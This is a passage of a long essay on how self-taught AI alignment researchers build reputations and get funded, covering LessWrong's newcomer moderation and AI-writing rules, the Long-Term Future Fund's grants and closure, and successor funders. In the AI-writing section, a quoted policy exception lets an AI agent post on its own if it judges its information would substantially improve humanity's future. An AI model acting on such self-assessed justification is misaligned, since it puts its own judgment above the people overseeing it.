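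One person who had helped design the forum thought the system was clearly not working. He had wanted very high standards, which he expected to be hard to explain, and had hoped to compensate by making membership matter as little as possible. The review queue of August 2021 came closer to that goal than the old form had. The moderators had resisted such a queue because authors would spend days on posts that were then rejected, and because giving feedback on everything would take two or three full-time staff. They reduced both problems by publishing each submission on LessWrong whether or not the forum accepted it, and by promising only a sentence of feedback. The queue did not make the membership standards any clearer, but newcomers who want to impress a funder need readers more than they need membership.

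### The influx of 2023

In April 2023, so many people were coming to LessWrong to talk about AI that its moderators decided they could no longer let everyone learn the site's customs by taking part. In *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy*, they announced that new users would need some karma before they could vote, and that new users' comments would stay hidden until a moderator approved them. In the first weeks, the moderators rejected about nine comments a day from newer users and found only two or three a day that met the standard.

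A moderator described a first post as "something like an admissions-essay" and advised anyone whose post about AI had fallen short to read for about 16 hours, spend another four trying to make progress on one small question, and then write up what they had found. This is little work compared with a degree, and the advice is much more specific than the FAQ's old suggestion to read four series of posts. Moderators can also judge the resulting write-up in a few minutes.

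The same moderator discouraged newcomers from submitting long manifestos. He thought they should build some credibility with shorter posts before asking others to evaluate a whole worldview. Soares's textbook reviews would probably still pass as first posts. But moderators might reject an essay as long and abstract as *Simulators* if it came from a stranger, before any reader could decide whether it was profound or obvious.

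Stricter moderation may also discourage people who would write good posts. One user said the notice about applications would have made them revise a first post for too long or abandon several ideas. Another thought the notice was meant to have this effect. The moderator worried about the effect because the people most likely to take such a warning seriously are also more likely to have written something good.

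The risk of groupthink is harder to manage. Moderators expect authors to know the standard replies to common objections, but the site's core readings total more than half a million words. The moderators acknowledged something "sketchy" about rejecting criticism. They advised critics to show that they understood the reasons for a common LessWrong view and then attack those reasons. That is good advice, and the public page of rejected posts lets people check whether moderators are rejecting arguments just because they dislike them. But a critic who finds the site's assumptions implausible has little incentive to spend 20 hours studying them first.

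### Writing with a language model

By March 2025 LessWrong also had a policy on text written by AI. Established users could use a language model as an assistant, but they had to add significant value and vouch for everything in the result. As a rough guide, they were expected to spend at least one minute on every 50 words. First-time writers may not submit any AI-written text. A copy of the policy stored in April 2025 contains only the rules for established users, so LessWrong seems to have added this ban later.

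An AI agent can help write a post, but a person has to be the main author and vouch for it, much as Janus vouched for Claude's comment. The only exception is for an agent that has good reason to think its little-known information would substantially improve humanity's future.

Moderators estimated that they were then receiving four or five AI-written posts a day, and found them much worse than other posts. They had only a few minutes for each new user, so they relied heavily on style to recognise AI-written posts. One moderator was already finding this harder and expected it to stop working soon.

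Readers' votes were not a reliable safeguard either. One user compared two of their own comments from the same discussion. The comment written with Claude's help had 13 upvotes and the one written without it had only the user's own vote, but a moderator thought the unaided comment was better.

A non-native speaker of English objected that the policy punished people whose ideas were their own but who needed help with grammar and technical terms. The moderators had no time to investigate each case, so they refused to make exceptions for second-language writers or people with ADHD. One moderator regretted this, but pointed out that the policy put non-native speakers back where they had been before language models existed. Another non-native speaker was happy to risk a few mistakes. Still, the policy is harder on some writers than others, because someone in Kagoshima or Haifa has fewer chances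 to meet a funder in person and so relies more on written English.

### The revision of March 2026

In March 2026 LessWrong admitted that its rule against writing in the typical style of an AI assistant had in effect banned AI-written text. Moderators had enforced the rule fairly consistently on new users but very inconsistently on established ones. The new rules allow AI-written text, but authors must put it in a marked block that names the model. This includes text that a person wrote and a model substantially edited, or that a model wrote and a person edited. Authors do not need a block for code, light editing or facts that a model helped to find.

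A detector now checks established users' posts too, and the site automatically rejects a post if too much of the text outside the marked blocks looks AI-written. New users gained little from the change, because moderators are still unlikely to approve a first post that is mostly marked blocks.

The moderators' main reason was that a post is a kind of testimony. Readers assume that the author believes each sentence and can explain it. If they ask why the author is so confident about a claim, they learn little from hearing that a model wrote it and the author isn't confident. Funders have the same interest because they want to learn what an applicant understands.

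Neel Nanda, the interpretability researcher who had pushed Riggs to be more rigorous, objected that the rules seemed to cover his own posts. He often dictates a draft, has Gemini turn the recording into prose in his usual style, and edits the result. He listed four posts he thought he would have had to mark, including a popular guide to entering his field, and said he would rather have broken the rule or published elsewhere than mark them. The moderators replied that tidying dictation counted as light editing, and that all four posts had scored zero on their detector. This satisfied Nanda, but a newcomer who misread the rules as he had would be less likely to get a personal explanation.

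Other users worried that the detector wrongly flagged honest authors. One cited a test in which a different detector, GPTZero, gave long human-written essays an average 15% chance of being AI-written, though that average doesn't show how many essays GPTZero would have rejected. The same critic argued that scrupulous authors would obey the rules and write more slowly, while others would cheat. In *A letter to the Editor*, a new member who supported the basic rule was surprised by how many posts moderators had rejected as AI-written, and soon thought of borderline cases.

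Another critic asked why anyone would spend weeks guiding an AI system through alignment research if readers would dismiss the result as rubbish once it was marked as AI-written. A moderator answered that authors were free to have a model do the research, provided a person wrote it up. He did not think current models could produce useful alignment research by themselves, and he expected that once models could, most of it would come from AI companies first. His answer is fair for now, but it is less welcoming to outsiders than the argument for the forum in 2018, when its developers hoped strangers would prove themselves there.

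One moderator thought the new rules were too lenient. He wanted the blocks of AI-written text to look more like quotations, because publishing a sentence implies that it is worth reading as well as true. A reader who agreed called writing something oneself "a proof-of-work" that language models had greatly weakened.

The EA Forum chose a milder rule. *EA Forum LLM-use policy* (Tremlett and Francis, 2026) rejected both a ban and complete freedom, and from May 2026 asked authors to disclose AI-written text at the top of a post. Some people disclosed uses that did not matter, while others claimed to have substantially edited posts that they had barely touched. In July the EA Forum (2026) replaced disclosure with automatic labels based on a detector's score. The moderators had found the detector remarkably accurate, which suggests that reliable detection had lasted longer than LessWrong's moderator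 feared.

The preprint server arXiv also uses a detection algorithm. The CERN Courier reports that arXiv requires some suspended authors to submit work that has already passed peer review. They typically need three such papers before arXiv lifts the restrictions. That would be much harder for someone working alone than for a university researcher with experienced co-authors.

### What a fluent post is worth now

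None of these rules can make good prose as strong a sign of research ability as it was in 2020, because anyone can now write fluently with a language model. Suppose that 10 of a fund's 100 applicants have real research ability. Before language models, perhaps eight of those ten and nine of the other 90 could have written a convincing technical post. An applicant who had written one would then have had an 8 in 17 chance, or 47%, of being able. If a model lets all 100 write one, the chance falls to 10%, the same as for an applicant picked at random. A result that other people can reproduce is still useful evidence. If five of the able applicants and two of the others have one, an applicant with such a result has a 5 in 7 chance, or 71%, of being able.

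A detector is of limited help with this because it examines the wording rather than the reasoning. LessWrong's moderators featured a post on solar storms whose author had used a language model for research. A reader later showed the post to an expert and reported that most of its plasma physics was wrong. After reading the report, a moderator who had defended featuring the post conceded that it contained more errors than he would have wanted, although he still thought its main argument was sound. The 2026 rules would not require a label for such a post if the author had written the sentences, since they allow facts that a model helped to find. A commenter suggested the better test of whether authors can defend each claim without the model's help, which a fund manager can check in a short call.

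Runnable code and clear results, like those in the sparse autoencoder posts, are therefore worth more than they used to be. They show that a finding is real, but they are weaker evidence of the author's skill now that models also write code. Notes on how the author chose the experiment and dealt with a bad result are better evidence of skill. A long track record also helps, especially if much of it dates from before models could write a plausible research post. Wentworth, Byrnes and Kosoy all have work from that period, which someone starting in 2026 cannot have.

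Employers have noticed a similar problem with code. Teichman's interviewees for MATS Research in late 2025 expected automation to raise the standard for newcomers. Experienced engineers can spot and correct badly designed code from a model, while beginners often accept it and build on it, leaving a colleague to rewrite the result. Organisations expected that within two to five years they would need fewer junior people to carry out technical work, and more who could choose good questions and check what AI systems produced.

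Most technical organisations wanted people who could run experiments quickly within an existing programme, but a majority expected people who invent new lines of research, as Wentworth and Kosoy had done on LessWrong, to become more valuable within two years. This could eventually favour the kind of researcher the forums used to produce. When a reader asked how well the forecasts in a similar MATS report from 2024 had held up, Teichman replied that nobody had formally checked. It would be risky to spend years on an original agenda in the hope that such jobs will appear.

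A post would not be enough to get one of these jobs either. Some employers thought that even a three-month fellowship was too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision. They gave little weight to academic references, because "every professor says their students are brilliant", and wanted mentors they knew to assess applicants in a standard form. Others suggested four-week trials, which would let them test four or five times as many people. Such trials would suit self-taught applicants better than references, since a good post would only have to get them a trial.

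## The Long-Term Future Fund, 2017 to 2026: money for individuals

Researchers needed money to live on until a four-week trial with an employer began, and many independent researchers got it from the Long-Term Future Fund. Wentworth, Kosoy and Riggs all lived on its grants for part of their time in alignment, while rmoehn left the field after the fund turned him down. The fund's nine years of grants are therefore a good test of whether someone could go from forum posts to a career without an employer.

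The Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants between 2017 and 2026, worth just under $35 million in total (Lundin 2026, *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*). That is less than the single $36 million grant that funds Redwood Research, a research non-profit (Stan 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*).

### From 34 grants a year to 263

In 2020 the LTFF considered applications in three rounds a year. By the time it made the grants that Bergal, Habryka and colleagues described in *July 2021*, it accepted applications at any time. The fund then grew quickly, as the figures from Bergal's *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* show. The last row uses Lundin's totals, and the last column is based on an assumed cost of $100,000 per year of research.

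| Period | Applications | Grants | Share funded | Total | Average grant | Months of research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 211 | 34 | 16% | $1.3M | $38,000 | 4.6 |
| March 2022 to March 2023 | 878 | 263 | 30% | $9.1M | $35,000 | 4.2 |
| 2017 to 2026 | – | over 820 | – | just under $35M | $42,000 | 5 |

Nearly a third of all the grants came in the year from March 2022. Applications had roughly quadrupled since 2020, yet the share that succeeded had almost doubled. Bergal thought the open application form had brought in good projects that other funders never saw. Money was also easier to find for most of that year, because FTX did not collapse until November 2022.

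The LTFF's acceptance rate of 30% is high for an open call. ACX Grants, a competition that the blog Astral Codex Ten runs for projects of all kinds, funded 42 of 654 applications, or 6%, according to *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025). UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, chose the first 60 grantees of its Alignment Project from more than 800 applications, or under 8%. But acceptance rates depend on who applies and how much they ask for, so the higher rate doesn't show that the LTFF was easier to convince.

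### What an average grant could pay for

The figure of $100,000 a year comes from a reply in Zhang (2023), *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, a question-and-answer session on the EA Forum. The reply used it as the likely cost of funding one more alignment researcher. It is close to the $90,000 Wentworth expected to make in 2021 and the $80,000 a year Riggs received. At $100,000 a year, the average grant in the fund's busiest year paid for about four months of work.

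This comparison is rough because many grants were not salaries. Some paid for events, training programmes or university study, and some individuals needed only a little money to finish a project. Leaving out that year's $316,000 grant for SERI MATS lowers the average only from about $34,600 to $33,500. Several large grants together could have raised the average much more, in which case a typical individual received even less than the average suggests.

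The same reply worked out what it would cost to support a researcher permanently. If investments return 10% a year after inflation, a fund needs

$100,000 ÷ 0.10 = $1 million

for each person. Everything the LTFF ever gave away would have supported 35 people on this basis. A return of 10% is optimistic, and at 7%, which is closer to the long-run average for American shares, the number falls to 24.

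The LTFF was never trying to do this. According to the reply, the main benefit of many such grants was the chance that the recipient would turn out to be surprisingly good at alignment research. A fund looking for such people should make many short grants. With $1 million it can support one person indefinitely or 29 people for about four months each, and it will probably learn more from the 29. Most of them, however, will need another source of income within the year.

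The LTFF funded some people repeatedly. Riggs had four half-year grants in a row, Wentworth had several, and the fund supported McCaslin three times. Their income still depended on each renewal, and in some years the LTFF was short of money or slow to decide.

### Waiting for a reply

Fund managers generally worked three to ten hours a week on top of their main jobs, and Bergal suspected their hours were falling. She had been unsure whether people doing good research should take on the extra work, which made it harder for her to recruit them. EA Funds had one full-time employee, Caleb Parikh. In September 2023, a participant in the question-and-answer session put the LTFF's total staff time at about 1.5 full-time jobs.

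If that figure also holds for the previous year, 1.5 people working 40 hours a week for 48 weeks had 2,880 hours, or a little over three hours for each of the 878 applications. That time had to cover references, correspondence and payments as well as reading. No manager could question every stranger with an unfamiliar theory at length, the way Habryka publicly questioned Wentworth about natural latents.

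One manager decided most applications, and the chair reviewed the decisions. Bergal wrote that the fund had gone from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine". An applicant's chances could therefore depend heavily on which manager read the application. Turnover made this worse, because a manager who understood someone's research might have left before the grant came up for renewal.

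The median reply time from January 2022 to April 2023 was 29 days. The mean over the fund's whole history was 54 days, although Bergal warned that this figure was very unstable. A few very long delays usually explain a mean so far above the median.

Because replies can be slow, someone living on a six-month grant who wants to be reasonably safe would apply for renewal about two months before the money runs out, with only four months of work to show. If they are rejected, they may have just a few days to find another income. A doctoral student, by contrast, is still paid while waiting two months for a supervisor to read a chapter.

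In the 2023 session, readers complained about the delays. One pointed out that the website still promised an answer within eight weeks, when the average was already about two months. He understood that applicants might have to send several emails and wait weeks more for an update, even when the fund was already weeks past its deadline. Parikh doubted that the other large funders in effective altruism were any faster. A commenter who had raised money for charities guessed that most foundations took three to six months.

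Zhang, who had recently joined the fund almost full-time, largely agreed with the critic. He admitted that as a manager he had often felt he did not have things together "on a basic level". The comparison with foundations is fair to the managers but less relevant to their applicants. An established charity can usually pay its staff while it waits for a foundation to decide, but an individual with rent to pay may have to accept a job before the fund decides.

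### FTX and the shortage of 2023

After FTX collapsed, people who had lost other funding applied to the LTFF, while donors had less to give. Every decision became harder because approving one good application now meant refusing another. At least one manager was also busy dealing with the aftermath. Bergal wrote that the fund had been significantly less reliable in the eight months after the collapse.

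By September 2023 the LTFF was holding back applications it would previously have approved, hoping for more donations, and trying to pass some of them to other funders. Applicants who met the old standard therefore waited longer and might still get nothing. Many came from SERI MATS and wanted to continue research they had begun there. Their applications were better than usual and especially urgent.

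Applicants had few alternatives. Bergal also worked at Open Philanthropy, a much larger funder, which she said had no open application process for technical AI safety research at the time. Only one person there worked full-time on grants in that area. She estimated that about 10% of the LTFF's higher-rated applicants had also applied to one of Open Philanthropy's programmes.

A reader asked what the managers would say to people they rejected. Zhang answered that the decisions were very hard and the managers would often get them wrong. He encouraged people to continue projects they still believed in, if necessary in their own time, and suggested that others take well-paid jobs and donate. For a programmer who had left such a job to study alignment, the second suggestion could mean returning to it, even if their research was good.

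The LTFF also depended on a few large donors, so a researcher whose work was valued by readers and a fund manager could still lose their income if one donor stopped giving. In 2021 the fund received $675,000 from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, through another grant programme. This was equal to more than two-thirds of the $982,469 it awarded to 18 grantees in the period covered by the *July 2021* report.

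### Known applicants and strangers

Formally, anyone could apply to the LTFF at any time, without an introduction, for almost any project that might improve the long-term future. The former fund manager who commented on Bergal's post thought the fund was much less open in practice, because managers with little time or training relied on their personal networks. They could therefore easily support effective altruists and LessWrong readers, but were much less likely to notice a promising person from outside those groups.

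This manager had left because of other work related to FTX. They chose not to return, partly because they had grown sceptical of moving money mainly "within existing social circles with relatively little supervision". The criticism is one person's impression, but it deserves more weight than a rejected applicant's complaint because the manager had seen who got money and why.

The overall acceptance rate doesn't show whether applicants the managers already knew did better than strangers. In the busiest year, the fund had 878 applicants and made 263 grants, a rate of 30%. Suppose the managers knew 300 of the applicants and approved 180 of them, along with 83 of the 578 strangers. The overall rate would be the same, but known applicants would have had a 60% chance and strangers a 14% chance. To show whether anything like this happened, the LTFF would have had to publish separate results for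 the two groups.

Wentworth's guide lists forum writing as one of three ways to convince a fund manager. Posting on forums made the fund more open by giving strangers a way to become known. Habryka ran LessWrong and helped decide LTFF grants, so a good post could reach a decision-maker before its author had thought of applying. But people who did equally good work elsewhere, or who disliked the site, did not have this advantage.

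It also became harder for people without contacts at the fund to learn what its managers wanted. In the fund's early reports, managers explained at length why they had supported people such as Kosoy and Shimi, so newcomers could compare those cases with their own. When applications increased, Bergal stopped requiring the reports, and the fund relied on a public database instead. She also let some recipients stay out of the database. Between January 2022 and April 2023, 11% of the money went to undisclosed grants. Bergal defended both changes, saying they left time for more and better grants.

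The former manager thought the LTFF should hire people with more time, even if they had less expertise. Bergal was doubtful because she had found that weaker evaluators sometimes rejected excellent applications or missed serious problems. She couldn't tell from their summaries when they had, so she had to read the whole application herself, which slowed everything down. One reader suggested training junior staff to look for possible harms and sending only the risky cases to a senior manager. This would have saved time, but a good application from a stranger might still have failed if the junior evaluator didn't understand it.

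### Why the fund closed

According to the EA Forum's *Transformative AI Fund* page, the closure was announced on 11 August 2026. Zhang recalled in 2023 that people had been talking about replacing the LTFF with a programme inside a larger organisation since he joined in early 2022. He had become more pessimistic about such replacements while the fund's workload kept growing.

Parikh, who by then led the LTFF, gave several reasons for closing the fund in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund at EA Funds* (2026). Few others were making grants in AI safety when the fund began in 2017, but by 2026 other funders had large programmes for technical research and career changes. He and the other managers also had other work they thought would do more good. The fund's reputation rested on their personal judgment, so when they decided to step back, they preferred to close it rather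 than give its name to a new team.

His other main reason was legal, since EA Funds was by then part of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity. When a charity gives money to another charity, the recipient's status is some assurance that the money will serve a charitable purpose, but when it funds an individual, it has to establish this itself. Parikh wrote that most of the LTFF's grants caused no difficulty, but that many of the ones he was most excited about did, including grants to individuals, companies and projects close to political advocacy.

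Such grants took up a disproportionate amount of time and created legal or reputational risks for the Centre. Parikh noticed that he was starting to consider only grants that were practical for the Centre. He thought its caution was reasonable but did not want to work under it. A fund manager may therefore like an independent researcher's work and still find an organisation easier to pay. Parikh added that the new fund could still make grants of this kind, and that EA Funds and the Centre were working on simpler procedures.

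The LTFF had about $3.7 million left. It set aside about $2.8 million for people who had already applied and for other projects within its remit, mostly through a new platform called Lightcone Commons. The other $0.9 million or so went to start the Transformative AI Fund. At $100,000 each, the full $3.7 million would have supported 37 researchers for one year.

The arrangement created a conflict of interest because Habryka was both an LTFF manager and the founder of Lightcone Commons. His organisation waived its usual fees on the LTFF's contribution. A commenter welcomed this but pointed out that the greater danger was bias in who received the money. In such a small field, many recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them. The commenter considered this unavoidable and acceptable if everyone acknowledged it. That view is realistic, but acknowledging the bias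 does little for applicants without those connections.

### The Transformative AI Fund

The Transformative AI Fund is an attempt to fix the LTFF's staffing problem. It has a full-time head, Lowe Lundin, and was hiring another full-time grant-maker when it launched. Lundin promised open applications and quick, reliable replies, but would not set a target response time until he was sure he could meet it. He recognised that people who wait too long for an answer may choose a doctorate or a safer job instead.

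Individuals can apply to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*. Its page lists grants, typically of $10,000 to $150,000, for people starting a new project, and also mentions training for researchers. Parikh hoped the fund would remain a well-known place where people with promising early projects could apply without an introduction.

Its priorities are nevertheless different. Lundin argued that the field already had plenty of fellowships, courses and upskilling grants but too few organisations to employ the people they trained. He expected far more money to arrive soon and thought large donors would need organisations to give it to. A first grant of $25,000 could let a founder run a small pilot that no large institution would consider.

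More organisations would also mean more jobs, which could help self-taught researchers more in the long run than another short grant. But a founder has to hire people and manage a budget, and forum posts are poor evidence of either skill. The LTFF's former manager said that busy managers tended to fund individuals because new organisations took so long to assess. The full-time staff have more time to assess organisations properly, so individuals may lose that advantage.

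The fund also began with only $0.9 million, enough for about 26 grants of the LTFF's average size in its busiest year, or six of $150,000. Lundin was trying to raise much more. He promised a first quarterly report by the end of 2026 and asked people to judge the fund by its reports instead of its launch announcement. No list of its grants appears to be public yet, so its stated openness to individuals can't be checked against the grants it has made.

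### Lightcone Commons

Parikh expected the first round of Lightcone Commons, Lightcone Infrastructure's new platform, to distribute $15 million to $25 million. Even the lower figure is more than the LTFF gave away in its busiest year. The money would come from funders including Tallinn, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, where some LTFF managers planned to continue part-time.

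The platform separates the people who judge applications from the people who pay. Evaluators rank projects in the order they would fund them. Funders decide which evaluators to trust and how much money to allocate according to each one's rankings, or choose projects themselves. Two funders who want to support the same project split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving in that round. For example, if one is giving $3 million and the other $1 million, they would pay $60,000 and $20,000 towards an $80,000 research grant.

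This could help an unusual applicant, because one enthusiastic evaluator may be enough to get them funded. But an evaluator with $500,000 to distribute gives nothing to someone ranked below $600,000 worth of other projects. A newcomer also has to impress an evaluator whom a funder already trusts, so personal reputation still matters both when funders choose evaluators and when evaluators rank applicants.

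The evaluators' pay may also favour organisations. According to Lightcone Commons, they receive 2% of the money that funders allocate to them. An evaluator who directs $1 million therefore earns $20,000 whether it goes to one organisation or to a dozen researchers, but reading a dozen proposals takes longer. A conscientious evaluator might read them anyway, and some may specialise in small grants.

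The blogger thezvi, an evaluator in the first round, wrote in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that any individual, non-profit or company was welcome to apply, and expected the round to distribute about $20 million. The short form on Lightcone Commons' *Apply* page has questions about what applicants are working on, what they would do with the money and who is involved, plus some practical details. Applicants can edit their answers after submitting them.

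If an individual's work counts as charitable, the platform arranges fiscal sponsorship, in which a charity takes legal responsibility for the money. This deals with part of the difficulty Parikh described. Some funders can also support non-charitable work. People in any country may apply, but the platform warns that sending money to Russia or India is close to impossible, so self-taught researchers there will probably need other funding.

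Lightcone Commons had decided the first round's grants by mid-November 2026 and published a report on what it had funded. The share that went to people working alone indicates their chances better than the eligibility rules do, because an eligible individual can still lose to an organisation. Lightcone Infrastructure planned to hold a round about every three months.

### Other money, and where it comes from

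Manifund, the charitable funding website that supported some work on sparse autoencoders, gives experts a budget to spend on projects they choose. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 331 grants by 22 of these experts, totalling $5.1 million. The average grant is about $15,400, which would fund someone for less than two months at $100,000 a year. Zhang thought Manifund was faster than the LTFF, and understood that the LTFF's slowness was a major reason for Manifund's programme. Applicants still have to get an expert's attention.

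Larger programmes mostly reach people through institutions. The British government's Alignment Project has £27 million, probably about as much as the LTFF gave away in nine years, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Its applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. This is a good sign for the field, but it helps a university researcher who wants to move into alignment more than it helps a programmer with a series of LessWrong posts.

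Much more money may be coming. Lundin cited an estimate that wealth from AI companies could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to what people intend to give to charity, with much of the early spending going to AI. In September 2026 Stan reported that the next wave of money for AI safety depended on two companies going public. One of them may already have done so, since Chen (2026) noted in late November, in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, that Anthropic had been listed.

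Chen also asked how well funding for AI safety would survive a crash in which leading AI companies lost perhaps 80% of their value. Employees of those companies are important donors, and he suspected that Tallinn and Moskovitz also had much of their wealth in AI. One person he consulted reported a 10% estimate from Claude for the chance of such a crash within two years, but would have guessed higher. Neither estimate is reliable, but the risk resembles the one that FTX exposed. This time several donors could lose money at once, and AI companies would probably hire less, so an independent researcher could lose both a grant and the most obvious alternative, a job at one of those companies.
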